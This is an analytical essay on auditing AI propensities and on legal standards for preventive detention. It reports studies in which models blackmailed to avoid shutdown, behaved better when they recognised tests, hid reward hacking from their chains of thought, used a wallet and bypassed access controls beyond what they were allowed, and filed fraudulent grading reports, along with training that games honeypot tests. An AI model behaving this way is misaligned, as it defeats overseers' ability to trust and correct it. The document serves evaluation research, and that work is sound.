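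A model's rate of a behavior within a single situation may be closer to 0% or 100% than one would expect. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, gave 25 models more than 2,000 personal dilemmas, each with two courses of action, and asked every model for advice 20 times per dilemma. Even where human participants were evenly split, a model's answers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on average. The models were instructed to commit to one option, which ruled out hedging but did not force them to pick the same option each time. If purchasing agents are similar, the 30 false statements may come from a handful of scenarios in which the agent lies on almost every run. The auditors would then learn far more from adding new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

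Leaving one kind of situation out of an audit can therefore change the measured rate substantially. If one negotiation in 1,000 is of a kind that always makes the agent lie, that kind alone adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate, a third of what the auditors measured. If they had left it out, their results would not have revealed the omission. Deliberate misuse makes this problem worse for models than for concrete blocks, because people who want a model to misbehave will look for a situation in which it does and, once they find one, use it repeatedly.

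*Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how features of the environment affect models' behaviour, warns that differences in propensity between models are particularly hard to establish when the models also differ in skill, training and awareness of their situation. For example, a weaker model may break fewer rules only because it doesn't get far enough into the task to have the opportunity.

### Placing a tendency on a scale

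In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argued that most published propensity scores are single numbers that change with the mix of situations in the benchmark. They adapted a method from educational testing that estimates a pupil's ability separately from the difficulty of each question. The standard method assumes that more ability always helps, whereas a propensity can cause errors by being either too strong or too weak. In one of their examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15 compared with $10 and $5. An overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, so both get the question wrong.

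The method gives each model a position, θ, on a scale for the tendency. On the scale for risk, zero is neutral, positive numbers mean caution and negative numbers mean boldness. The position is latent, which means that nobody observes it directly and it has to be inferred from answers. Each question has a window, from a lower limit b₁ to an upper limit b₂, of positions that should lead to the right answer. A language model, GPT-4.1, sets the windows by following a written guide that describes seven levels from −3 to +3. The probability that a model answers correctly is then

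P = A × σ(a′(θ − b₁)) × σ(a′(b₂ − θ))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when x is 0. The first σ is small for a model below the window and the second is small for a model above it, so their product forms a hill over the window. The slope parameter a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 controls how steep the sides are, where a is a basic slope and r is half the width of the window. The constant A = 1/σ(a′r)² makes the top of the hill exactly 1.

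For a question with a window from −2 to 1 and a basic slope of 1, r is 1.5, a′ is about 1.95 and A is about 1.11. A model with θ at −0.5, the middle of the window, succeeds with probability 1.00. The probability falls to 0.55 at the upper edge, where θ is 1, and to 0.14 where θ is 2. Without the two adjustments, even a model in the middle would succeed with probability only 0.67, and narrower windows would lower that further.

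The last step is to estimate θ from a model's answers by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the position that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. A success on the question above is strong evidence against a position of 2, where a model would succeed only 14% of the time, and a failure is strong evidence against −0.5. Each test set has about 250 questions with various windows, which together usually narrow θ down well.

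Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this on twelve language models and four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They instructed each model to show a tendency at seven different strengths. In most cases the estimated position followed the instruction closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more, though one model's position on introversion barely followed it (0.12). Without any instruction, the models differed widely; Llama 3.2, for example, was strongly inclined to take risks, at −2.79 on risk aversion.

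They then checked whether such information helps predict performance on six existing benchmarks that were not designed around a tendency. A statistical predictor first used ratings of the skills each question required to estimate whether a model would answer it correctly. They then added ratings of the tendencies each question called for. On benchmarks left out of the predictor's training, this improved predictions for ten of the twelve models. The chance that the predictor ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure rose by 0.019 on average (p = 0.0068), a small gain of about two more correct rankings in every hundred. On new questions from benchmarks included in the training, the gain was 0.0015 and not statistically significant. The improvement on unfamiliar benchmarks supports the ratings of the questions more directly than the estimates of each model's position.

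A high probability of success means that the model's position lies inside the question's window, so its tendency fits the demands of the task. It does not show that the model behaves lawfully, because the task defines what counts as success. If a negotiation exercise rewards the lowest price, its window might favour a model that is willing to bluff, and an agent that invents a rival offer would succeed. A test for lawfulness has to include the legal rule in its definition of success. The window would then often have only one edge, because the law of deceit sets no upper limit on truthfulness. The method allows for this, since letting the upper limit go to infinity turns the hill-shaped curve into the ordinary rising curve that testers use for ability.

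*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach in October to 28 tendencies, grouped into survival, needs, personality, influence and values. The list includes risk aversion, the need for power, altruism and Machiavellianism, but has no separate entry for honesty. One language model wrote 8,376 questions and stored an intended window with each, and another rated the questions without seeing those windows. In the 8,374 usable ratings, both limits matched the intended ones exactly in 30.5% of cases and were within one level of them in 83.2%. Agreement varied a lot by tendency, with exact matches on 62.1% of the questions about cooperativeness but only 6.2% of those about psychopathy.

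One level on a seven-level scale can make a large difference. In the worked example, raising the window's upper limit from 1 to 2 would increase the success probability of a model at level 2 from 0.14 to 0.54. Romero and colleagues also say that the comparison checks only whether the questions and the ratings are consistent. AI models produced both using the same written guides, and there was no independently correct answer to compare them with. The exercise didn't measure any model's propensities, and other researchers have yet to test the battery.

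### What has the propensity?

The purchasing agent consists of a model's weights, written instructions from the company, and software that lets it read files and send e-mails. An auditor could say that the tendency to make false statements belongs to the weights, to the weights with these instructions, or to the whole deployed agent.

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) measured how much instructions can affect a model's answers. It combined five language models with five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and had the 25 combinations judge the kindness of one another's answers without knowing which combination wrote them. Each combination's score was an average of these judgments, with more weight given to judges that scored well themselves. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21%. Chang and colleagues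 took the 21% as a sign that models have dispositions of their own that persist across prompts.

That reading is plausible, but the split depends on which personas were tested. The 79% covers all differences between personas within the same model, including cases where a persona changed one model more than another. With five similar personas, the model would have accounted for a larger share. The choice of questions matters too. In a separate comparison of five models without personas, Grok 4 ranked fourth for kindness on questions from a Reddit forum and second on messages that volunteers had written to chatbots.

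Lewis discussed a similar puzzle about colour. If a disc gives him a sensation of yellow whenever he is near it, one can say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the two together form a system with a disposition. He thought the choice made no difference in simple cases. It matters for an AI agent because other people will recombine its parts. Two companies' agents may behave quite differently even if they are built on copies of the same weights, which share the same dispositions. The e-mail filter lowers the rate of false statements for the agent that has it, but not for a competitor's agent that uses the same model without a filter.

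A test should cover the system that someone has to make a decision about. A company that is about to deploy the purchasing agent should test it with its real instructions, tools and filter. A developer that sells access to a model needs results across many kinds of instruction, including bad ones, and should say which kinds it tried. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes that existing safety tests mostly put questions to language models, and objects, as its title indicates, to relying on the answers to judge agents. Asking a model about itself can also mislead, since Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended impulsive choices.

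### Do outputs reveal the disposition behind them?

Even a well-designed audit observes only what a model does in the situations the auditors chose. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that such outputs "do not uniquely identify the dispositions that produced them". A model might refuse to lie because it gives weight to honesty, because something in the prompt looks like a test, or because it is waiting for a better opportunity, and the transcript would be the same in each case. Zare draws on Aristotle's idea of character as a stable disposition and concludes that alignment requires approved behaviour to persist when incentives and evaluators change.

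Zare proposes that researchers push a model's internal states away from their normal pattern, keep pushing for a while, then stop and see whether the model returns to appropriate behaviour by itself. They would run the same test on a second system that behaves identically in ordinary tests but acquired that behaviour differently. If both recovered equally well, the test would have failed to tell them apart. She adds that recovery alone doesn't show that a disposition is good, because a bad one can be just as stable.

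One reply is that a decision about release may need only the rate. If two purchasing agents make false statements equally often in every kind of negotiation they will meet, their suppliers receive equally many false statements, whatever the agents' internal workings. Zare herself calls behavioural evaluation "indispensable" and says that a system which repeatedly causes harm cannot be excused by its inner character. There may also be little alternative to judging models by their behaviour. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, practically all useful safety assessments are currently behavioural, because researchers do not understand models' internals well enough to use them to evaluate safety rigorously.

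The reply is convincing only insofar as the agents' rates are equal in every kind of situation they *will meet*. Suppose one agent makes false statements when it loses track of its files, and the other does so when it judges that the supplier has no way to check. Both might score 0.3% on the same test set. Auditors who measured the rates separately for suppliers who can check and suppliers who cannot would find the difference without examining either model's internals. Much of what looks like a hidden disposition would likewise show up in the rates if auditors broke them down by kind of situation.

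Auditors cannot analyze situations that they failed to imagine or cannot stage, though. For example, they cannot stage a situation in which the model correctly recognizes that nobody is testing it. They have to extrapolate to such situations from their tests, so the reason a model behaved well in a test becomes part of the evidence about how it will behave in them. The cause of a fault also matters to a developer who wants to fix it, since an agent that misreads its files needs different retraining from one that exploits ignorance.

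## How well do tests before release predict conduct after it?

When a supplier sues over a false statement by an AI purchasing agent, the court can read the e-mail she received. Auditors who tested the agent before its release had to predict from simulated negotiations what it would write to real suppliers. Their prediction could be wrong because a harmful act may be too rare to appear in the test, or because the model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Training may also have improved the model's conduct only in situations that resemble the test, and users may use it in conditions that nobody tested.

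Developers accept that tests miss some failures. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, wrote that some failures appear only under the full range of real use. She proposed having AI models search real conversations for user responses that suggest a model has done something wrong. This can catch failures that no auditor imagined, but only after they have reached a user.

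### Acts too rare to see

Suppose the purchasing agent had made no false statements at all in 10,000 simulated negotiations. If its true rate is p, and each negotiation is independent of the others, the chance of a clean record in n negotiations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask how high p could be before a clean record would be surprising, and they treat a result as surprising if its chance is below 5%. The highest rate that passes is the solution of

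(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on the rate of false statements after 10,000 clean runs. That would mean up to 300 false statements in a million negotiations, though the true number could be zero. The 95% confidence usually attached to this bound means that if the rate were above 0.03%, fewer than one audit in twenty would come out clean.

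An auditor can also use the rule to work out how much testing she needs. To support a rate of one in a million, she would need about three million runs without the behaviour. Anthropic's September audit had about 4,100 sessions per model, so a behaviour that never appeared in them could still occur in up to about 0.07% of such sessions. Those sessions were designed to provoke misconduct, so the rate in ordinary use might well be lower. When the behaviour does appear, the true rate could be higher or lower than the observed one. The 30 false statements in 10,000 negotiations, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 0.20% to 0.43%.

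All of this assumes independent runs, and auditors break that assumption when they repeat scenarios. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models usually gave the same advice each time they faced the same dilemma. If auditors run each scenario m times, and the correlation between runs of one scenario is ρ, then n runs are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 500 scenarios, 20 runs of each and a correlation of 0.9, the 10,000 runs are worth about 550. The upper bound rises from 0.03% to 0.54%, or 5,400 acts in a million. Auditors who have seen no bad acts also have no way to measure ρ for that act, so they have to borrow a value from some related behaviour.

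Errors can be correlated after release too, because every copy of the agent has the same weights. A change in the format of a popular price list could trigger the same false statement in thousands of negotiations on one morning. A low average rate would not protect the company from so many failures at once.

The bound also depends on the grading. If the judge model detects only half of the false statements, 10,000 runs with none detected support a bound of 0.06% instead of 0.03%.

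### Tests that the model recognises

More runs do not help if the model behaves differently because it is in a test. Kolt and colleagues list the ability to recognise safety tests among the known problems of current AI systems. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two apart. Given one random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human participants. Both did better on material showing an AI agent at work than on ordinary chats. Newer models are probably better at it.

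A model's ability to recognize tests matters only if it behaves differently when it does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional job in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one version, they told the model to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. This doesn't prove that the model's judgment about the situation caused the difference, because whatever made a run seem real may also have made blackmail more likely.

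*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by the evaluation company Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides better causal evidence. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking an instruction. Across 26 evaluations, its rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they were being evaluated, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert action. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model doesn't believe it is being tested.

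Suppose the purchasing agent recognises 80% of the simulated negotiations as tests, and makes false statements in 0.1% of those and 1.1% of the rest. The auditors would measure a rate of 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1.1% = 0.3%. If the agent recognised every real negotiation as real, its rate in use would be 1.1%, so a company with 100,000 negotiations a year would have false statements in about 1,100 of them, rather than the 300 expected from the audit. The auditors could look separately at the runs in which the agent mentioned a test, but it might recognise other tests without saying so.

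An unrealistic test can also make a model look worse than it is. The Anthropic paper *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Claude tended to treat the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and then acted as AI characters in fiction often do. The experiments used models whose basic training predated the scenario's publication, so the models could not have read about it. Auditors who reuse a published test on newer models can't take this precaution.

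### Training that improves the score

In trying to reduce this kind of misconduct, Kutasov and colleagues showed how a test can lose its predictive value. They used three honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave: one offered an opportunity for blackmail, one for sabotaging research, and one for framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

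Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios similar to honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave. The rate of misconduct on the honeypots fell only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%. However, this training did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits that covered a wider range of behaviour. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much less common in general.

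Another method worked better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. These conversations were quite unlike the honeypots, where the AI itself has to decide what to do, but they produced the same improvement on the honeypots with about one twenty-eighth as much training text. The resulting model also did best on overall misconduct in a broader audit. Two models can therefore have almost the same score on a test and behave differently elsewhere. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial honeypots, had a blackmail rate close to zero. In situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had the honeypot training.

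This supports keeping a regulator's test scenarios secret, but also suggests that secrecy is not enough. Kutasov and colleagues trained on thousands of model-written scenarios that were similar in structure to the test scenarios, rather than on the test scenarios themselves. Any developer could do the same after reading a general description of the test. A regulator should therefore ask what the developer trained on, and should include kinds of scenarios that the developer could not have anticipated.

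The experiments are limited because they mostly used two of Anthropic's smaller or older models. The broader audit was also Anthropic's own. Even an audit that covers more kinds of behaviour cannot test everything, and Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the honeypots does not guarantee safety in every situation.

### Changed surroundings

Even an honest and realistic test may cover the wrong setting. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the training against harmful behaviour used chats in which the model had no tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough when people mostly used models for chatting, but not once the models could act on their own. A smaller change made a difference in the research-sabotage test, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Companies commonly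 rename a model when they build it into a product, so a developer that tests it only under its original name may get too favourable a result.

Companies also increasingly have several agents work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers. The study used five Anthropic models and typically ran each one about 30 times in each arrangement.

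In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. They could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if the program treated no one without sepsis. The researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

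With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs scored 59 percentage points lower on safety than the single agent's, which is about 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28. The gaps were 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two weaker models. In another task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Someone who had tested only a single Mythos Preview agent could not have predicted either gap, and someone who had tested teams only on the recommender would have been badly wrong about the sepsis task.

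Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to one another. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Averaged across the models, single agents had a 24-percentage-point advantage, which fell to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. This is suggestive, but the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. They also used an AI model to identify the behaviours in the transcripts and told it how well each program had performed, which may have influenced its labels despite an instruction to rely on quotations. On the recommender task, the explanation worked consistently for only one model.

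The teams did much better on sepsis when the project manager wrote a safety specification and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety. Ordinary reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. So the company that deploys a model can lose or restore the good conduct the developer measured, depending on how it organises the agents.

The sizes of these gaps can't be taken as estimates for teams in general, because the researchers tested only Anthropic's models and chose the two programming tasks because earlier work had already found a gap there. People could also disagree about whether a program that saves more money but catches fewer patients is "misaligned" when the instructions demanded both saving money and catching patients. Either way, the study found that the same model chose differently in a team.

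### Written reasoning and the mental element

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning seems to offer evidence of what the model knew or was trying to do, which a transcript of its outward conduct cannot. If the purchasing agent wrote that no rival had made an offer but that inventing one would lower the price, a reader would naturally compare this to knowledge and intention in the law of deceit.

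OpenAI has published reasoning of this kind in its reports on misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model in testing that found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet the testers had not given it, and used the wallet to make a payment. Its reasoning first raised whether it had permission, then justified the payment on the ground that the details were public and the funds "effectively abandoned". In another case, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data, after repeatedly questioning in its reasoning whether this was ethical.

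If a person had written such a record, a prosecutor would find it useful. The defence might too, because a genuine belief that property has been abandoned can defeat a charge of theft. When a model writes one, it is unclear whether the reasoning led to the payment or merely provided an excuse for it. But the text does show that the question of permission came up, which makes a simple oversight less likely.

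Training can make a model's written reasoning much less reliable as evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run with the penalty on reasoning did not yield a production model.

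If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. An auditor who counted only the mentioned hacks would have reported a small improvement.

Reasoning that doesn't mention hacking is therefore weaker evidence of innocence after such training. Suppose that 10% of a model's solutions are hacks and that honest solutions never mention hacking. If the reasoning fails to mention 11.2% of the hacks, a solution whose reasoning mentions no hack has about a 1.2% chance of being a hack. If it fails to mention 36.4% of them, the chance is about 3.9%. An explicit plan to deceive remains informative in both cases, although the model might be writing fiction. Before relying on a clean chain of thought, an auditor or a court would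 need to know whether the developer had ever penalised what the model wrote there.

Some models can also control their written reasoning to a considerable degree when instructed to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew it when the model was released because the benchmark that measures the ability did not yet exist.

### Checking predictions against incidents

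The most direct way to find out whether audits predict conduct would be to compare predicted rates of behaviour with observed ones. Before release, auditors would record the rate they expect for each behaviour in each kind of situation. After release, someone would count the same behaviour in real use, under the same definition, and divide by the number of times it could have happened. The comparison would have to cover more than one model, since a single good prediction might be luck.

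Several of the cases OpenAI has reported cannot show whether a test before release predicted what happened after it, because they occurred before release. OpenAI announced its reporting system in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, in September 2026, together with six reports, and by mid-October it had described 19 cases. Kanchwala notes in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the first six arose in training and evaluation and involved unreleased models. The wallet payment also happened during testing.

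Misconduct during a test can have real effects if the model has access to the internet. The hospital data came from a real government website. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which prevents such incidents but makes the tests less like real use.

The cases also suggest that incident counts are incomplete. Forlini reports that most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In the hospital case, the automated grader had marked some of the model's responses correct. In a case from October, a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. If a developer can overlook misconduct in its own tests for months, it will probably miss some of what happens on its customers' computers. An audit that predicted more incidents than anyone reported might therefore still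 have been right.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws on a wider range of sources. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and acted deceptively. The list doesn't include the total number of uses, so it can't show how common such incidents are, but auditors can still use the cases to find scenarios to add to their tests.

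Developers could get closer to a proper comparison by replaying the beginnings of real conversations, with personal details removed, and letting the new model continue them. Such a test would start from a realistic mix of situations and be harder for the model to distinguish from real use. It would not cover situations that arise only because the new model can do more than the old one, and tests of agents would still need simulated tools.

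### What auditors can claim

It is much easier to show that a behaviour exists than that it is absent. If the purchasing agent invents a rival offer in one transcript, and somebody has checked the files and the grading, that is enough to show that the agent can do so in that situation. The auditors still have to check that their own instructions did not create the behaviour, and they can learn little from one transcript about how often it occurs.

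Auditors are also good at finding common faults. If the agent makes false statements in one negotiation in 1,000, then 10,000 independent runs are almost certain to include at least one such negotiation. If the rate is one in a million, the chance is only 1%. These figures apply only to the kinds of negotiation that the auditors sampled. Running a single agent, however many times, would not have revealed what happened in the sepsis teams.

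A careful report on the purchasing agent would therefore describe what was tested, give the range of uncertainty around the 0.3%, and include how often the agent appeared to recognise the test and whether its training had included similar cases. The company could reasonably conclude from this that the agent sometimes lies to suppliers and needs a safeguard. If the auditors had found no false statements, they could have reported that and given an upper bound on the rate of false statements in negotiations like the ones they ran, but they would have had no basis for certifying that the agent is honest.

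## When does the law judge what a person is likely to do?

A judge who sends a patient to a mental hospital or keeps a defendant in jail until trial relies partly on a prediction of what that person will do, as does a tribunal that stops a doctor from practising. These decisions are exceptions to the law's usual practice of waiting for an act or a harm. Courts have allowed them, but with conditions on what officials must prove, how convincing the proof must be, and how soon the case must be reviewed.

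### Commitment to a hospital

In December 1975, police arrested Frank Addington for threatening his mother, and she asked a Texas court to commit him to a state hospital indefinitely. Addington conceded that he was mentally ill and disputed only that he was probably dangerous. Over six days, a jury heard about his threats to his parents, his assaults in hospital and the property he had damaged, and two psychiatrists testified that he was probably dangerous to himself and others. The jury found that he needed to be in hospital. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court had to decide how sure a jury must be in such a case.

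The justices required "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between "more likely true than not" and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under the lower standard, the two sides would share the risk of a mistake about equally, which is unfair when one of them may lose his liberty. The higher standard works for "specific, knowable facts", such as whether the accused committed the act, but the justices doubted that a state could ever use it to prove that someone is both ill and likely to be dangerous. They also relied on the fact that doctors and relatives go on observing a patient and can correct a mistaken commitment. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a critique of the decision, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt.

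Kansas chose that higher standard for its Sexually Violent Predator Act of 1994. The Act lets the state confine a person, often at the end of a prison sentence, if a jury finds beyond reasonable doubt that a mental abnormality or personality disorder makes him likely to commit further sexual violence. He must also have been convicted of a listed offence or, in some cases, only charged with one. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposed the law, pointed out that a charge could be enough. A court reviews each confinement every year.

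In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court upheld the Act by five votes to four. Leroy Hendricks had a long history of abusing children. At his trial, according to the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, he agreed with the state doctor's diagnosis of paedophilia and said that he could not control his desires when he was "stressed out". The majority held that the state had to prove some further factor, such as a mental abnormality, in addition to predicted danger.

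Michael Crane's case was harder because the state's own experts agreed that his disorders did not make him unable to control himself. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the state must prove "serious difficulty in controlling behavior", but not a total lack of control. Without that limit, states could use commitment to lock up ordinary repeat offenders, whom the law is supposed to punish instead. The majority cited an estimate that 40% to 60% of male prisoners could be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder, one of Crane's diagnoses. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that a man with "a will of steel" may still be dangerous if he has a delusion that every woman he meets is inviting his advances.

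The doubts in *Addington* and the high standard in Kansas are easier to reconcile if one separates confidence from risk. A jury can be sure that a man is likely to offend without being sure that he will. The standard of proof sets how confident the jury must be, and the word "likely" sets, rather vaguely, how large the risk must be. An audit likewise needs an uncertainty range for the measured rate and a maximum tolerated rate to compare it with.

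### Detention before trial and after a sentence

The Bail Reform Act of 1984 allows an American federal judge to keep a person in jail before trial because of what he might do if released. The Act covers only people arrested for certain serious crimes. The government must show probable cause to believe that the person committed the crime, and must prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety. The defendant may have a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's. A judge who orders detention must give written reasons, and the defendant can appeal immediately.

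In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld the Bail Reform Act of 1984 by six votes to three. Prosecutors had described Anthony Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family, and the trial judge reasoned that the family's business would continue if he were out on bail. The majority classed pretrial detention under the Act as regulation, not punishment, and held that public safety can sometimes outweigh a person's liberty.

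In reply, Justice Thurgood Marshall imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime, and that much of it happens at night. On the majority's reasoning, he argued, a dusk-to-dawn curfew for everyone without a job would also count as mere regulation. He also noted that the government had agreed to release Salerno's co-defendant, Vincent Cafaro, once Cafaro became an informant. The majority's best answer to the curfew example is probably that the Act applies only to people who have been arrested and whom the government has reason to suspect of a particular serious crime, though those people are still legally innocent.

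German courts can hold some offenders after they have served their sentences. Daniel Ilnseher murdered a woman in 1997, when he was 19, and served ten years. In 2012, after 24 days of hearings, a regional court ordered his continued detention. It relied on two outside psychiatrists. One was convinced that he still suffered from sexual sadism, and the other said only that the disorder could not be expected to have disappeared. The court found a high risk that he would kill again.

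In *Case of Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the applicant's challenge to his detention, but did not accept that a tendency to commit crimes is a sufficient ground for detention. The European Convention on Human Rights lists the permitted grounds. One is to prevent an offence, which the judges took to mean a concrete and specific offence, particularly as to its time, place and victims. LawEuro's *Right to liberty and security (Article 5)* describes a different ruling, which allowed brief, purely preventive detention on this ground to stop imminent violence by spectators.

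Ilnseher's detention fell under a different ground, which covers people "of unsound mind". The state must show through objective medical evidence that the person has a true mental disorder. The disorder must be serious enough to require confinement, and the confinement may last only as long as the disorder does. Officials must also have considered milder measures and found them insufficient. German law requires a court to review such detention every year. In *Schnepp v. Germany*, a detainee complained to the European Court of Human Rights that his review had come more than five months late.

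| Kind of detention | What the state must show | Standard | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental hospital (Texas) | Illness, and a need for hospital care to protect the patient or others | Clear and convincing evidence | Periodic, with release once the danger has passed |
| Sexual offenders (Kansas) | A past offence or charge, a disorder, likely repetition, serious difficulty with control | Beyond reasonable doubt | Yearly |
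| Before trial (US federal courts) | Probable cause for a serious crime, and no safe conditions of release | Clear and convincing evidence of danger | Immediate appeal |
| After a sentence (Germany, Ilnseher's case) | A true disorder, a high risk of very serious crime because of it, no adequate milder measure | Objective medical evidence, which the court must examine strictly | Yearly |

Ilnseher also argued that the detention was a second punishment, under a law that did not exist when he committed the murder. The European Court of Human Rights found no breach of the ban on heavier retroactive penalties. A post on the blog Strasbourg Observers (2017) had argued before the ruling that preventive detention in Germany was still a penalty, even in a therapeutic setting. As in the dispute between Marshall and the majority in *Salerno*, much depended on whether the judges called the confinement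 punishment.

### How accurate are the predictions?

Psychiatrists and courts often use scoring tools to estimate the risk that someone will be violent. Seena Fazel and colleagues reviewed the evidence on these tools in the BMJ in 2012, covering 73 samples and 24,827 people. A tool's positive predictive value is the share of people flagged as risky who go on to offend. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*, a later paper on predicting violence in hospital, gives the median value in Fazel's review as about 41%. At that rate, a state that detained everyone flagged would hold about 14 people who would not have offended for every 10 who would.

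According to the National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*, 52% of the people whom risk assessment tools flagged for any kind of offence went on to offend, but only 23% of those flagged by tools for sexual offences went on to commit one. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools were good at identifying low-risk people, but that the evidence did not support using them as the only basis for detention, sentencing or release.

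A newer review, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), is no more encouraging. It covers 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals. Its measure of accuracy is how often a tool gives a higher score to a patient who later offends than to one who does not, and chance would give 50%. For violent reoffending, the pooled results ranged from 64% to 72%. The highest result came from a set of ten questions about the patient's history. The full questionnaire that contains them scored 69%, so its other questions, about the patient's current state and future plans, did not clearly help. Positive predictive values ranged from 30% to 74% in the few studies that reported them.

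Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias. Only one study had checked calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 20% of the people rated at 20% risk go on to offend. Most studies counted only offences in official records, so a patient rated high-risk who attacked someone without being caught would appear as a false alarm. The studies also had to leave out anyone whom doctors considered too dangerous to discharge.

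Many of the false alarms come from the base rate, which is the share of the whole group that goes on to offend. If b is the base rate, s is the share of future offenders that the tool flags, and c is the share of everyone else that it correctly clears, then

positive predictive value = sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b))

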